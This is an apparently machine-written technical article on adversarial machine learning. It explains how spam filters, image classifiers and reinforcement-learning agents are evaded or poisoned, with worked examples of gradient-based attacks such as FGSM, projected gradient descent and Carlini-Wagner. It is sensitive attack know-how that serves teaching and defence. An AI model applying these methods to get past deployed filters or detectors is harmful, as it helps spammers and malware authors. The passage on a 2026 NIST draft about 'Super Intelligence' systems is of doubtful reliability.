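# Evading deployed machine-learning classifiers and manipulating systems that learn from feedback

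## Classifiers, learning agents and what it means to evade them

Adversarial machine learning is the study of attacks on systems that learn from data and of defences against them. The field grew out of computer security, where learned software sorts email, files and network traffic, and some of the people who produce those inputs want the software to make mistakes. Most machine learning relies on the assumption that a model will be used on data similar to its training data. Spammers deliberately break that assumption by rewriting their messages until they get past the filter. Researchers have since succeeded with similar attacks on software that recognises faces, transcribes speech and reads road signs.

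An *evasion attack* alters an input to an already trained model so that the model gives the wrong output. The altered input is an *adversarial example* if it keeps its meaning to a person or its function, as when a spam message still advertises a product or a malicious file still runs.

### What a classifier computes

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes, here spam and legitimate mail. Software first turns the message into a list of numbers, its *features*. A toy filter at a university might use only three features, the number of times the words "free", "winner" and "thesis" occur. A prize offer that contains "free" twice and "winner" once becomes x = (2, 1, 0). An attacker can exploit the choice of features. According to Biggio and Roli's *Wild Patterns* (2017), a history of the field, spammers began in 2005 to put their text inside attached images, where a filter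 that counts words cannot read it.

The filter multiplies each count by a weight and adds a constant to get a *score*:

$$g(x) = w \cdot x + b$$

Suppose the weights are w = (1.5, 2.0, −1.5) and the constant b is −1. The weight for "thesis" is negative because the word appeared mostly in legitimate mail. The prize offer scores 2 × 1.5 + 1 × 2.0 − 1 = 4. The filter marks a message as spam if its score is zero or more, and delivers it otherwise. Zero is the *threshold*, and the points where g(x) = 0 form the *decision boundary*. This filter's boundary is a flat plane, while a neural network's is a curved surface in a space with many more dimensions.

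The operator chooses where to put the threshold. In *Better Bayesian Filtering*, the programmer Paul Graham argued that losing a legitimate message is so much worse than letting a spam through that the two should count as different kinds of error. An operator who agrees will let doubtful mail through, which also means that spammers need to change their messages less to evade the filter.

Nobody writes the weights by hand. Training starts from messages with known labels and measures how wrong the filter is on each, with a number called the *loss*. A common choice first converts the score into a probability of spam, p = 1/(1 + e^(−g(x))), and then takes −ln p as the loss if the message really was spam, or −ln(1 − p) if it was not. For the prize offer p is 0.98 and the loss is 0.02. Had the same message scored −0.5, p would be 0.38 and the loss 0.97. The *gradient* of the loss lists how fast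 it changes as each weight changes, and training moves the weights a small step in the opposite direction:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,(p - y)\,x$$

Here y is 1 for spam and 0 for legitimate mail, and η is the step size. The constant b follows the same update rule, with 1 in place of x.

An attacker can also use a gradient, that of the score with respect to the input, to change the input while the weights stay fixed. For a linear filter this gradient is w, so anyone who knows the weights knows how much each word raises or lowers the score. Each added "thesis" lowers it by 1.5. Adding three brings the prize offer from 4 down to −0.5, so the filter delivers it, and the recipient sees the same offer with some stray words at the bottom.

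### Evasion, poisoning and the filter that retrains

The attack just described left the filter unchanged. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2013) makes this part of the definition of evasion, under which the attacker may alter inputs at the time of use but may not change the training data. *Poisoning* is the corruption of the data or feedback from which a system learns. A spammer who adds prize offers labelled "legitimate" to the training set will lower the weight of "winner", so that ordinary spam gets through undisguised.

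The distinction is clear as long as training ends before use begins. But many filters keep retraining on the mail they receive, so one message can both evade the filter and change what it learns. Suppose the disguised offer, now x = (2, 1, 3), reaches an inbox, nobody complains, and the system files it as legitimate. The filter then takes one training step with η = 0.5, which is far larger than a real filter would use for one message but makes the effect visible. The weights become roughly (1.12, 1.81, −2.07) and b becomes −1.19. The original, undisguised offer now scores 2.87 instead of 4, and the spammer needs to add only two words to get it through instead of three.

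If the recipient complains and the system files the message as spam, the same step moves the weights to about (2.12, 2.31, −0.57) and b to −0.69. The filter now catches the disguised offer, but it also sends a student's note with "free" once and "thesis" once to the spam folder, because the note's score rises from −1 to 0.87. An attacker who wanted the university to lose its own mail would prefer this result.

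### Stating what the attacker can do

A spammer who does not have a filter's weights cannot use an attack that requires them. Researchers therefore begin with a *threat model*, a statement of the attacker's goal, knowledge and abilities.

The spammer usually wants what Biggio and Roli call an integrity violation, in which the bad message passes and everything else works as before. Making the filter bury legitimate mail is an availability violation, and extracting information about the system, its users or its data is a privacy violation. Goals also differ in how specific the error must be. An attacker may want a stop sign read as anything else, or as a speed limit in particular. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) call the first kind of attack untargeted and the second targeted,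 which is the common usage. Biggio and Roli reserve "targeted" for attacks aimed at particular users or samples, so the word's meaning needs checking in older papers.

An attacker may know the training data, the features, the learning algorithm or the trained weights. A *white-box* attacker has the model's internals, while a *black-box* attacker can only send inputs and see outputs. "Gray-box" cases fall in between, such as a spammer who knows the features and the type of model and trains a stand-in on other mail. White-box attacks assume a lot of knowledge, but Vassilev and colleagues justify them as a test against the worst case. They regard black-box attacks as the most practical. Biggio and Roli urge caution about claims of "zero knowledge". Someone attacking a malware detector, for example, has to know at least whether it analyses a program's code or its behaviour when run, because inserting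 code that never executes has no effect on a detector that analyses behaviour.

Abilities are the changes the attacker can actually make. The spammer can add words freely, but deleting "winner" may spoil the offer. In malicious PDF files, Biggio and colleagues note, removing content is not feasible at all, and adding content can shift several features at once. Within those limits there is a *perturbation budget*, the largest change allowed, usually written ε. Biggio and colleagues put goal and budget together as a single problem:

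$$\min_{x}\; g(x) \quad \text{subject to} \quad d(x, x^0) \le \varepsilon$$

where x⁰ is the original message and d measures the distance from it. (They write d_max for ε.) They ask for the lowest score within reach because a message that barely crosses the boundary is fragile: the disguised offer at −0.5 fails as soon as the operator moves the threshold to −1.

For images, d is usually one of two norms of the change δ = x − x⁰:

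$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i| \qquad\qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

The L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single number, and the L2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance. Take an image of four pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. Changing one pixel by 0.05 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.05 and an L2 norm of 0.05. Changing all four by 0.03, up or down, gives 0.03 and 0.06. The single-pixel change is therefore larger in L-infinity but smaller in L2, so a budget of 0.04 in L-infinity allows only the spread-out change, while a budget of 0.055 in L2 allows only the single-pixel one. When every number changes, the gap between the norms grows with the size of the image. A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 numbers, and shifting each by 0.03 gives an L-infinity norm of 0.03 but an L2 norm of about 11.6, so a value of ε can't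 be interpreted without knowing which norm it refers to.

Neither norm suits email very well. Biggio and colleagues want the distance to reflect the attacker's effort or cost, and for spam they suggest limiting the number of words changed so that the message keeps its meaning. By that measure, the disguised prize offer is three words away from the original.

### Agents that act, and systems that go on learning

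Reinforcement learning trains a system, the *agent*, to make a series of decisions by trial and error. At each step the agent is in some *state* s, takes an *action* a, receives a number called the *reward* r, and moves to a new state that depends partly on the action. The *policy* π is the agent's rule for choosing an action in each state. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected total reward, E[r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …], where γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. A mail provider could use such an agent for unfamiliar senders. The state would be the sender's record so far, the actions would be to deliver, delay or block, and the reward might be +1 when a recipient opens a message and −10 when one complains. Blocking a sender today prevents the agent from learning whether tomorrow's message would have been welcome, and a policy, unlike a classifier, has to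 account for that.

The mail provider now has three different targets for an attacker. The toy filter with frozen weights is a *fixed classifier*. It always classifies the same message the same way, and an attack on it can consist of a single message.

An agent whose training has ended is also fixed, but it acts over many steps, and its opponent can exploit the order of events. A sender could send only legitimate mail for a month, then use that good record to get one day of spam through. The sender brings the agent into a state that it handles badly, without disguising any message or changing the agent's policy. An opponent trained to find ways of doing this is called an *adversarial policy*.

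If the provider keeps training the agent on opens and complaints, a sender with a thousand fake accounts can supply rewards by opening every message. This is *reward poisoning*, and its effect outlasts the attack because the changed policy stays in place until further training corrects it. A perturbation budget is also harder to state, because it has to limit both how much the attacker may change each reward and how many rewards the attacker may change.

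### Where the subject came from

Spammers were attacking learned filters before there was any theory of such attacks. Most filters of the early 2000s were Bayesian, meaning that they combined the spam probabilities suggested by individual words. In *So Far, So Good*, Graham (2003) pointed out that spammers could get past such a filter only by adding more good words or using fewer bad ones. Spammers were trying both, but Graham still reported a filtering rate above 99.7%. Evasion is difficult partly because good words differ between recipients, so "thesis" helps at a university but probably not at a plumbing firm.

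John Graham-Cumming showed a way round this at the MIT Spam Conference in January 2004, by using one learning filter to find words that would defeat another when added to a spam message. He sent himself 10,000 emails in the experiment, and a critic on a programming mailing list objected that a spammer could just collect words from the victim's web pages. Graham-Cumming (2004), in *spam classification breaker*, replied that he had tried that too. Around 40% of the uncommon words found near his email address were "pure ham" (ham is legitimate email), but the method worked less well than the original. He attributed the filters' weakness to their naivety, because they accept a good word wherever it appears. The toy filter has the same flaw, because a sum of word counts ignores order and context.

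Academic work followed at once. Dalvi and colleagues in 2004, and Lowd and Meek soon after, showed that a few well-chosen changes could trick linear spam filters and leave the message readable. In 2013, Biggio and colleagues showed that non-linear models could be evaded too, although researchers had hoped their curved boundaries would make this harder, and one earlier study of PDF malware had reported that they did. The team followed the gradient of the score to attack neural networks and support vector machines (classifiers that place the boundary to leave the widest possible gap between the classes). *Towards Adversarial Malware Detection* (2018) recounts that fewer than ten added keywords were enough to evade the linear support vector machine.

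Szegedy and colleagues, working independently in the same year, found that deep networks for recognising images fail when the images are changed in ways a person cannot see, and they coined the term "adversarial examples". Their paper drew so much attention that many later authors date the field from it. Biggio and Roli dispute this, and the earlier work on spam supports them. Vassilev and colleagues list a 1988 paper by Kearns and Li as an early instance of evasion. That seems questionable, since Kearns and Li studied malicious errors in the training examples, which is closer to poisoning.

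### How NIST classes these attacks

NIST intends its taxonomy to give other standards a common vocabulary. The latest final edition, from March 2025, sorts attacks by the type of system (predictive or generative), the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It classes evasion of a predictive system as an integrity violation at the deployment stage, which requires the attacker to control the inputs the deployed model receives. Black-box evasion has its own entry because it depends on the capability to query the model. Poisoning belongs to the training stage and is listed under availability if the attacker aims to degrade the model in general, or under integrity if the attacker aims for a particular wrong answer.

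This division into stages fits a frozen filter well but a retraining filter less well, since a single disguised message can belong to both stages. In the 2025 edition, only backdoor attacks require control of both training and test data. In these attacks, someone plants a trigger during training and presents it again in use. The half on predictive AI has no separate class for attacks that lead an agent into bad states or alter its rewards, though Vassilev and colleagues say that data poisoning applies to every learning paradigm.

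On 9 November 2026 Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2026) published a draft successor to the 2025 edition under the same title, with comments due by 18 December. The draft keeps the arrangement by method, life-cycle stage and attacker, and evasion and data poisoning are still among its keywords, but its emphasis is new. In its announcement, NIST (2026) described the draft as focused on attacks on "Agentic SI Systems", with SI, short for "Super Intelligence", where the 2025 edition wrote AI. The draft adds a separate index of these attacks beside the general one. The 2025 edition uses "agent" both for a reinforcement learner that interacts with an environment and, in the part on generative AI, for a language model that can take actions such as browsing the web or running commands. Much of the research on adversarial policies concerns the first kind, reinforcement learners that play games or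 control simulated bodies.

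## Computing a perturbation when the model is known

The spammer who added "thesis" three times knew the toy filter's weights and picked a word that lowered the score. A white-box attack on an image classifier uses the same idea, but an image has far more numbers to change, so the attacker needs to change each one only slightly.

### A linear classifier with 150,528 inputs

Suppose a linear classifier reads colour pictures of 224 by 224 pixels, with all 150,528 brightness values scaled between 0 and 1. Every weight is either +0.001 or −0.001, so no single value affects the output much. The attacker may change each value by at most ε = 8/255. Image files usually store brightness in whole steps from 0 to 255, so this limit is eight steps, or about 3% of the range.

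To push the score down, the attacker subtracts ε from every value with a positive weight and adds ε to every value with a negative one. Each change lowers the score by only 0.00003, but they all work in the same direction:

$$150{,}528 \times 0.001 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 4.7$$

A picture that started with a score of 2, and so a probability of 0.88, ends with a score of −2.7 and a probability of 0.06. (On a real picture the drop is a little smaller, because a value that is already 0 can't go any lower.)

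Now suppose the attacker tosses a coin for each value and adds or subtracts ε accordingly. About half the changes raise the score, half lower it, and they nearly cancel. The typical size of such a sum grows with the square root of the number of terms:

$$\sqrt{150{,}528} \times 0.001 \times \tfrac{8}{255} \approx 0.012$$

The probability stays at 0.88. Both changes have the same L-infinity and L2 norms, but one moves the score 388 times as far as the other.

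*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) introduced this argument. With n inputs and an average weight of size m, the score can move by εmn, which grows with the size of the image while ε stays fixed. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013) had already reported the contrast with random noise in experiments on handwritten digits. Computed changes averaging about 0.06 per pixel reduced accuracy to 0%. Random noise averaging 1 per pixel made the digits hard for a person to read, but the classifier still got 51% right.

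### The fast gradient sign method

A neural network has no single list of weights that shows how much each pixel matters, because the effect of a pixel depends on all the others. Close to a given image x, however, a straight-line approximation to the loss is often good enough:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \approx L(\theta, x, y) + \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y) \cdot \delta$$

Here θ stands for the network's weights, y for the correct label and δ for the change to the image. The gradient ∇ₓL is taken with respect to the image, not the weights. Backpropagation computes this gradient as well as the ones used in training.

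The last term is a sum with one entry per brightness value. If each δᵢ has to stay between −ε and ε, every entry is largest when δᵢ has size ε and the same sign as the gradient. That gives the *fast gradient sign method*:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

It needs only one gradient. For an L2 budget the same reasoning gives a step along the gradient itself, scaled to length ε.

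On a linear classifier with the logistic loss of the toy filter, the gradient with respect to the input is (p − y)w. When y is 1, p − y is negative, so the method subtracts ε from values with positive weights and adds it to the rest, as in the worked example. The method is exact in this case, since the loss always rises as the score falls. Goodfellow and colleagues tried it on a linear classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s, and with ε = 0.25 the classifier's error rate rose from 1.6% to 99%. A quarter of the brightness range is a large change, but the digits are almost pure black and white, and people can still read them easily.

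This can explain the weakness of real networks only if they are linear enough. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that they are less linear along the fast gradient sign direction than along a random one.

### Any wrong answer, or a particular one

The formula above gives an untargeted attack. In practice the image tends to land in whichever class was the closest competitor. For a targeted attack, Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, put the desired label t into the loss and reverse the sign:

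$$x' = x - \varepsilon \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, t)\big)$$

They often set t to the class to which the network assigned the lowest probability, which rules out easy successes such as getting it to confuse one breed of dog with another.

Making a classifier predict a chosen class is much harder than making it predict any wrong class. The evidence here is from *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, in which Carlini and Wagner (2016) attacked Inception v3, a classifier for ImageNet (a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes). For each image, they searched for a perturbation budget that worked, and they counted a success however large the change was. The fast gradient sign method caused an error on all 1,000 images, but it reached a randomly chosen class on only 2% of them and the least likely class on none.

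Carlini and Wagner treat an untargeted attack as a faster but often less accurate substitute for running a targeted attack against every wrong class and keeping the closest result. So they report results for targeted attacks on a random wrong class, the easiest one and the hardest one.

### Projected gradient descent

A larger budget often doesn't help a single-step attack, as Kurakin and colleagues found on an undefended Inception v3. The table gives the share of images that the network still classified correctly, compared with about 78% before the attack. Both attacks in the table aim at the least likely class.

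| Budget ε | One step | Repeated small steps |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 30.8% | 23.3% |
| 4/255 | 27.2% | 5.5% |
| 8/255 | 27.2% | 1.8% |
| 16/255 | 29.5% | 0.7% |

The one-step attack gets no better beyond 4/255 because it relies on a gradient computed at the original image, which becomes a less reliable guide the further the attack moves from that image. An attacker who takes small steps can recompute the gradient after each one.

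*Projected gradient descent* is the standard way to do this. (The name comes from minimising; the attacker here is climbing the loss.) For an L-infinity budget it goes as follows:

1. Start from a random point within the budget, by adding to each brightness value a random number between −ε and ε.
2. Compute the gradient at the current image and move every value by a small amount α in the direction of its sign.
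3. Project back into the budget. Any value now more than ε from the original returns to the edge of the allowed range, and any value below 0 or above 1 returns to that limit.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 a fixed number of times.

In symbols, with Π for the projection and S for the set of allowed changes:

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\Big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y)\big)\Big)$$

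An example with two pixels shows how the repetition helps. Suppose the budget is 0.1 and changing the pixels by a and b changes the loss by 2a + b − 15ab. The gradient at the original image is (2, 1). Both entries are positive, so the fast gradient sign method adds 0.1 to both pixels and raises the loss by 0.2 + 0.1 − 0.15 = 0.15.

The attack can instead take steps of 0.04, starting from the original image to keep the arithmetic simple. After two steps both pixels are up by 0.08, and the gradient for the second pixel has become 1 − 15 × 0.08 = −0.2, so lowering that pixel now raises the loss. The third step brings the second pixel's change back to +0.04 and takes the first's to +0.12, which the projection cuts to +0.1. After seven steps the changes are +0.1 and −0.1, and the loss has risen by 0.25, the most this budget allows. The single step went to the wrong corner because the second pixel's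 effect on the loss reverses once the first pixel has increased enough.

In this example every starting point leads to the same corner. A real network's loss has many separate peaks within the budget, so a climb may not end at the highest one. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) examined how much this matters by running the attack from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The peaks were far apart but almost equally high. The researchers conjectured that no attack using only gradients of the loss would do much better, though they accepted that a few isolated higher peaks might exist.

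Restarts still strengthen the attack somewhat. On a digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to resist attack, using 20 restarts instead of one lowered accuracy from 93.2% to 90.4%. *Understanding Sensitivity of Differential Attention through the Lens of Adversarial Robustness* (2025) reports higher attack success rates with three random starts per image on vision transformers, a newer type of network.

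How much projected gradient descent gains over a single step depends on the budget. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, compared the two on a small undefended network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. At ε = 0.02, accuracy was 97.67% under one step and 97.58% under twenty, because the loss is nearly linear over so short a distance. At ε = 0.15, the figures were 60.20% and 32.47%. The gap also appears on networks trained to resist attack. With a budget of 8/255, one that Mądry and colleagues trained for CIFAR-10 (small colour pictures in ten classes) had an accuracy of 56.1% under one step, 50.0% under seven and 45.8% under twenty.

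The choice of loss still matters when an attack takes many small steps. On Inception v3, Kurakin and colleagues caused more errors overall by stepping toward the least likely class than by stepping away from the correct class with no target. At 8/255, the network classified 1.8% of images correctly under the targeted attack and 26.4% under the untargeted one.

### The smallest change that works

Every attack described so far searches for the most damaging change within a fixed budget. A *minimum-norm* attack searches for the smallest change that produces the error. In the linear example, using the whole budget of 8/255 took the score from 2 to −2.7, but changing each value by 2/150.5 ≈ 0.013, or about 3.4/255, is enough to bring the score to zero. *Evaluating the Evaluators* (Cinà, Pintor and colleagues, 2025) treats the two kinds of attack as different compromises between causing a confident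 error and keeping the change small.

No such simple division works for a network. Szegedy and colleagues wrote the task as an optimisation problem: minimise the L2 norm of the change, provided that the network assigns class t and every pixel stays between 0 and 1. The class condition is either true or false, so it provides no useful gradient. They replaced it with a penalty and minimised a weighted sum of the distance and the loss for class t. *DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) introduced a different method for untargeted attacks. It treats the network as linear, computes the shortest way to a boundary, takes a step in that direction, and repeats until the label changes.

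Carlini and Wagner kept the weighted sum but changed the penalty. Their L2 attack minimises

$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \cdot f(x+\delta), \qquad f(x') = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} Z_i(x') - Z_t(x'),\; -\kappa\Big)$$

The Zᵢ are the *logits*, the raw scores for each class before the network converts them into probabilities. Suppose the logits are 5 for cat, 3 for dog and 1 for ostrich, and the target is ostrich. With κ = 0, f is 5 − 1 = 4. It falls as the ostrich logit approaches the highest other logit, and is zero once the ostrich logit is at least as high. After that, the search can only reduce the distance term, so it starts shrinking the change. With κ = 2, the search continues until the ostrich logit is 2 higher than any other, which takes a larger change but makes the network more confident in its error.

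Using logits rather than probabilities makes a large difference. At the start, the target's probability is close to zero and barely responds to small changes, so a penalty based on probabilities needs a huge weight c for the search to make progress. Nearer the boundary, the probability responds strongly, and the same weight makes the penalty far outweigh the distance term. On MNIST with random targets, the attack succeeded 44% of the time with the version of f built from probabilities and every time with the one built from logits.

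In a test on MNIST, the attack rarely worked when the weight c was below about 0.1, and when c was above 1 it always worked but made larger changes than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore search for the smallest c that succeeds, with a fresh run of gradient descent for each value they try. To keep pixels in range, they write each one as ½(tanh(u) + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for any u, and search over u. Finally, they round every pixel to one of the 256 values that an image file can hold. The changes are so small that rounding can undo the attack, in which case they repair it with a further search that adjusts one pixel value at a time.

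An L-infinity version needs a different distance term because the norm depends only on the largest change. Gradient descent shrinks that change while another grows, then alternates between the two. Carlini and Wagner instead penalise every change above a threshold, and lower the threshold by a tenth whenever all changes are below it.

All this makes the attack typically 10 to 100 times slower than earlier ones, though it still takes no more than a few minutes per image. On Inception v3, it got every image classified as the target class, even when that was the least likely class. For random targets, the perturbation's average L2 norm was 0.96, which is about half a brightness step per value if spread evenly over the image's 268,203 values.

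Biggio and Roli object to the interest in minimal changes for two reasons. They argue that a real attacker with budget left over would use it to make the error as confident as possible, and that an average minimum distance reveals little about the worst case at a given budget. The first objection seems right for security work, since a minimal example is as fragile as the disguised prize offer that scored −0.5. The second applies only if a study reports nothing but the average. Researchers who keep the distance for each image can count how many fall below any ε, which gives them the error rate at every budget from one set of runs.

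### Success against undefended image classifiers

Most of the well-known success rates date from 2013 to 2016 and concern undefended networks, so they are mainly of historical interest. Szegedy and colleagues found a visually similar adversarial example for every image they tried, on every network they studied. One of these networks, AlexNet, an early deep network for ImageNet, labelled a range of altered photographs "ostrich", although the average change was under two brightness steps per pixel value.

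Goodfellow and colleagues then showed that one step was often enough to cause a misclassification. At ε = 0.25, a neural network for MNIST misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) reported that one step halved the accuracy of Inception v3 on ImageNet, even with the smallest perturbations tested. Iterated attacks from the same year removed most of the remaining accuracy.

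These percentages are hard to compare. The fast gradient sign method had a 100% success rate in Carlini and Wagner's untargeted test on Inception v3, while Kurakin and colleagues report an error rate of 63% to 69% on ImageNet. The main difference is that Carlini and Wagner searched for a suitable ε for each image, while Kurakin and colleagues fixed it in advance.

Newer networks without a defence are no safer. In *Enhancing CLIP Robustness via Cross-Modality Alignment* (2025), projected gradient descent cuts the ImageNet accuracy of CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, from 62.1% to 1.1%, and a Carlini and Wagner attack cuts it equally far. *OTI* (2026) calls white-box attacks with full gradient access "nearly perfect". Defended networks are more robust. The top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench, a public leaderboard, keeps 73.71% accuracy under AutoAttack, a suite of four attacks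 that *VanillaBench* (2026) describes as widely accepted for such tests.

A low success rate may also just mean the attack was poor. Cinà and colleagues compared 102 attacks on nine networks and scored each by how close it came to the best result any attack achieved. APGD, a variant of projected gradient descent, scored 90.9% on CIFAR-10 in one software library and 26% in another. The researchers attribute such gaps to details such as the number of restarts or the choice of loss.

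### Words and other inputs that come in whole units

Rounding is a minor problem for images but the main difficulty for text. A gradient sign step with ε = 0.5 would change the prize offer's word counts from (2, 1, 0) to (1.5, 0.5, 0.5), but word counts must be whole numbers. Neural text classifiers turn each word into a long list of numbers, its *embedding*. The attacker can compute a gradient for those numbers too, but almost none of the possible lists corresponds to an actual word.

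The attacker therefore has to search over substitutions. The gradient still helps, because it gives a quick estimate of what each swap would do. If v is the embedding of a word, replacing the old word with a new one changes the loss by roughly

$$\nabla_v L \cdot (v_{\text{new}} - v_{\text{old}})$$

A 20-word message and a 30,000-word vocabulary allow about 600,000 single-word swaps, and one gradient can rank them all by estimated effect. There are about 170 billion pairs of swaps, so a search usually makes one promising swap, recomputes the gradient and repeats. HotFlip, which Hummel and colleagues cite as an early example, uses gradients in this general way to choose character and word changes. For a linear spam filter, the estimates are exact. Biggio and Roli recount that early attacks on such filters changed the words with the largest weights first, to alter as few words as possible.

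The search also has to discard swaps that change the meaning, such as replacing "free" with "costly", or that produce bad grammar. This leaves far fewer options than the raw count.

Small edits may achieve very little without a search for effective ones. Hummel and colleagues trained DistilBERT, a compact language model, to recognise spam text messages with 98.75% accuracy. They then made a fixed series of edits to a few spam messages, writing "netw0rk cust0mer", inserting spaces and adding "Thanks for your time." The model still classified every message as spam. Because they chose the edits without consulting the model, the result, like that of the coin tosses with the linear classifier, is little evidence of resistance to a real attack.

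## Why a change too small to notice can flip a decision

An attacker can use a gradient to find which way to change each pixel, but the gradient doesn't explain why such a small change is enough. According to *Towards Explaining Adversarial Examples Phenomenon in Artificial Neural Networks* (2021), researchers at first thought adversarial examples were improbable pockets scattered among ordinary inputs, like the rational numbers among the reals. Later experiments showed that they fill whole regions, so an explanation has to account for why they are common.

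### Small effects that add up

Goodfellow and colleagues attributed this weakness to linearity, which lets many tiny changes add up, as in the example with 150,528 inputs. They compared the effect to "accidental steganography" (steganography is hiding one message inside another), because the classifier responds only to the signal that lines up with its weights, even if other signals in the picture are stronger. If they are right, every linear classifier with enough inputs should have this weakness, and more inputs should make it worse.

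The prediction about size needs qualifying, because the number of pixels can't be the whole cause. Doubling a picture's width and height gives the classifier four times as many values to sum. But if training makes each weight a quarter as large, the picture's score stays the same and the attacker can change that score no more than before. How the weights came to respond to faint patterns also matters.

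The evidence for the linear explanation is mixed for deep networks. Many of these networks are exactly linear within small regions of the input space. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* took the explanation to mean that a picture and its adversarial version share a region. In its tests, the path between them crossed many regions, so the paper calls the explanation's basic assumption false. That seems right for this strict version, but a function made of many linear pieces can still rise fairly steadily, and one-step attacks often work.

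### The geometry of many dimensions

Another explanation applies to classifiers with decision boundaries of any shape. On a sphere with hundreds of dimensions, nearly every point is close to any region that isn't extremely small. In *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), Gilmer and colleagues studied this effect on artificial data, where a classifier has to tell points on one sphere from points on a larger sphere around it. They proved that even a small rate of ordinary errors puts a typical point near an error.

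The classifier's best case is for all its errors to lie in one round cap. On a sphere of radius 1 in 500 dimensions, a cap covering 0.1% of the surface is about 0.14 away from a typical point, while two random points are about 1.41 apart. Cutting the error rate to one in a million increases the distance to the cap only to 0.21.

Shafahi and colleagues, in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018), proved similar results for images with pixel values between 0 and 1, provided each class takes up enough of the space. *A Simple Explanation for the Existence of Adversarial Examples* (2019) objects that natural images may all lie near the middle of their class's region, far from any boundary, in which case such arguments don't apply.

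*The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) restates the theorem in a form that makes the condition easy to check. For a class that fits into a box of volume e^(−λn), the most the theorem can guarantee is that the probability of an error under attack is at least

$$1 - \frac{1}{2\pi\sqrt{n\gamma}}\,e^{-n(\pi\gamma - \lambda)}$$

Here n is the number of brightness values and γ is the average squared change per value. With n in the thousands, the guarantee is useful only if γ is at least about λ/π. Suppose the sides of the box are typically half the brightness range, so that λ = 0.69. The typical change per value must then be about 0.47, nearly half the range, which nobody would overlook. The theorem therefore can't explain why a change of two brightness steps succeeds, though it doesn't show that such a class is safe.

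*A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) shows that failure isn't inevitable even on the spheres by constructing a nearly perfect robust classifier for them, although standard networks are extremely hard to make robust on the same data. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, concludes that this geometry alone probably doesn't explain practical adversarial examples.

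*Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) attributes adversarial examples to the geometry of the network rather than that of the data. It argues that the set of inputs a network assigns to a class has far too many dimensions. If so, making networks robust would require reducing that number.

### Patterns that predict the label but that people do not use

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that attacks exploit real information in the data. They use "feature" for any number f(x) computed from an image. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average. It is also *non-robust* if an attacker with a small budget can reverse that agreement:

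$$\mathbb{E}[\,y f(x)\,] > 0 \qquad \text{but} \qquad \mathbb{E}\Big[\min_{\delta}\, y f(x+\delta)\Big] < 0$$

For example, suppose each picture has 10,000 brightness values, each on average 0.01 above mid-grey in cats and 0.01 below it in dogs, with independent random variation of about 0.1. Nobody could see this difference in brightness. But the sum of all deviations from mid-grey is about +100 for cats and −100 for dogs, and varies by about 10, so its sign almost always tells cats from dogs. An attacker who darkens every value of a cat picture by 0.02 moves the sum from about +100 to −100. Training for accuracy alone rewards a network for using this pattern.

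To test whether real datasets contain such patterns, the team trained a standard network on CIFAR-10. For each training image, they chose a target class, used projected gradient descent to alter the image so that the network predicted that class, and relabelled the image as the target class. The L2 budget for each alteration was 0.5, or about two brightness steps per value if spread evenly. They made one training set with random targets and another in which every class moved to the next one in a fixed order, so that all the cats had the label "deer". To a person, both sets looked like ordinary pictures with wrong labels.

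The researchers trained new networks on these images alone and tested them on unaltered photographs with the correct labels. They did the same with nine broad groups of ImageNet classes.

| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on grouped ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Altered images, random targets | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Altered images, next class in order | 43.7% | 64.4% |

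Random guessing would be right 10% of the time on CIFAR-10. The last row is the most striking, because a network that had learned from the visible animals would call a cat a deer, the next class in order. The new network gave that kind of answer for only 16.2% of CIFAR-10 test images. When the researchers instead computed the changes against an adversarially trained network (one trained on attacked images), 65.5% of the answers were the next class and accuracy was 5.8%. Without useful faint patterns to learn from, the new network learned the visible content along with its wrong labels.

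In a companion experiment, the researchers tried to remove the faint patterns from the training images. They rebuilt each image by starting from an unrelated picture and adjusting it to produce the same internal activity in an adversarially trained network as the original. Ordinary training on the rebuilt images gave 85.4% accuracy without an attack and 48.2% under attack with an L2 budget of 0.25, compared with 95.3% and 4.5% for ordinary training on the original images.

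### The published objections

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to comment. *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues, 2019) reports that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran, both sceptical at first, each reproduced the relabelling result with their own code, so the disagreement was about what the result meant.

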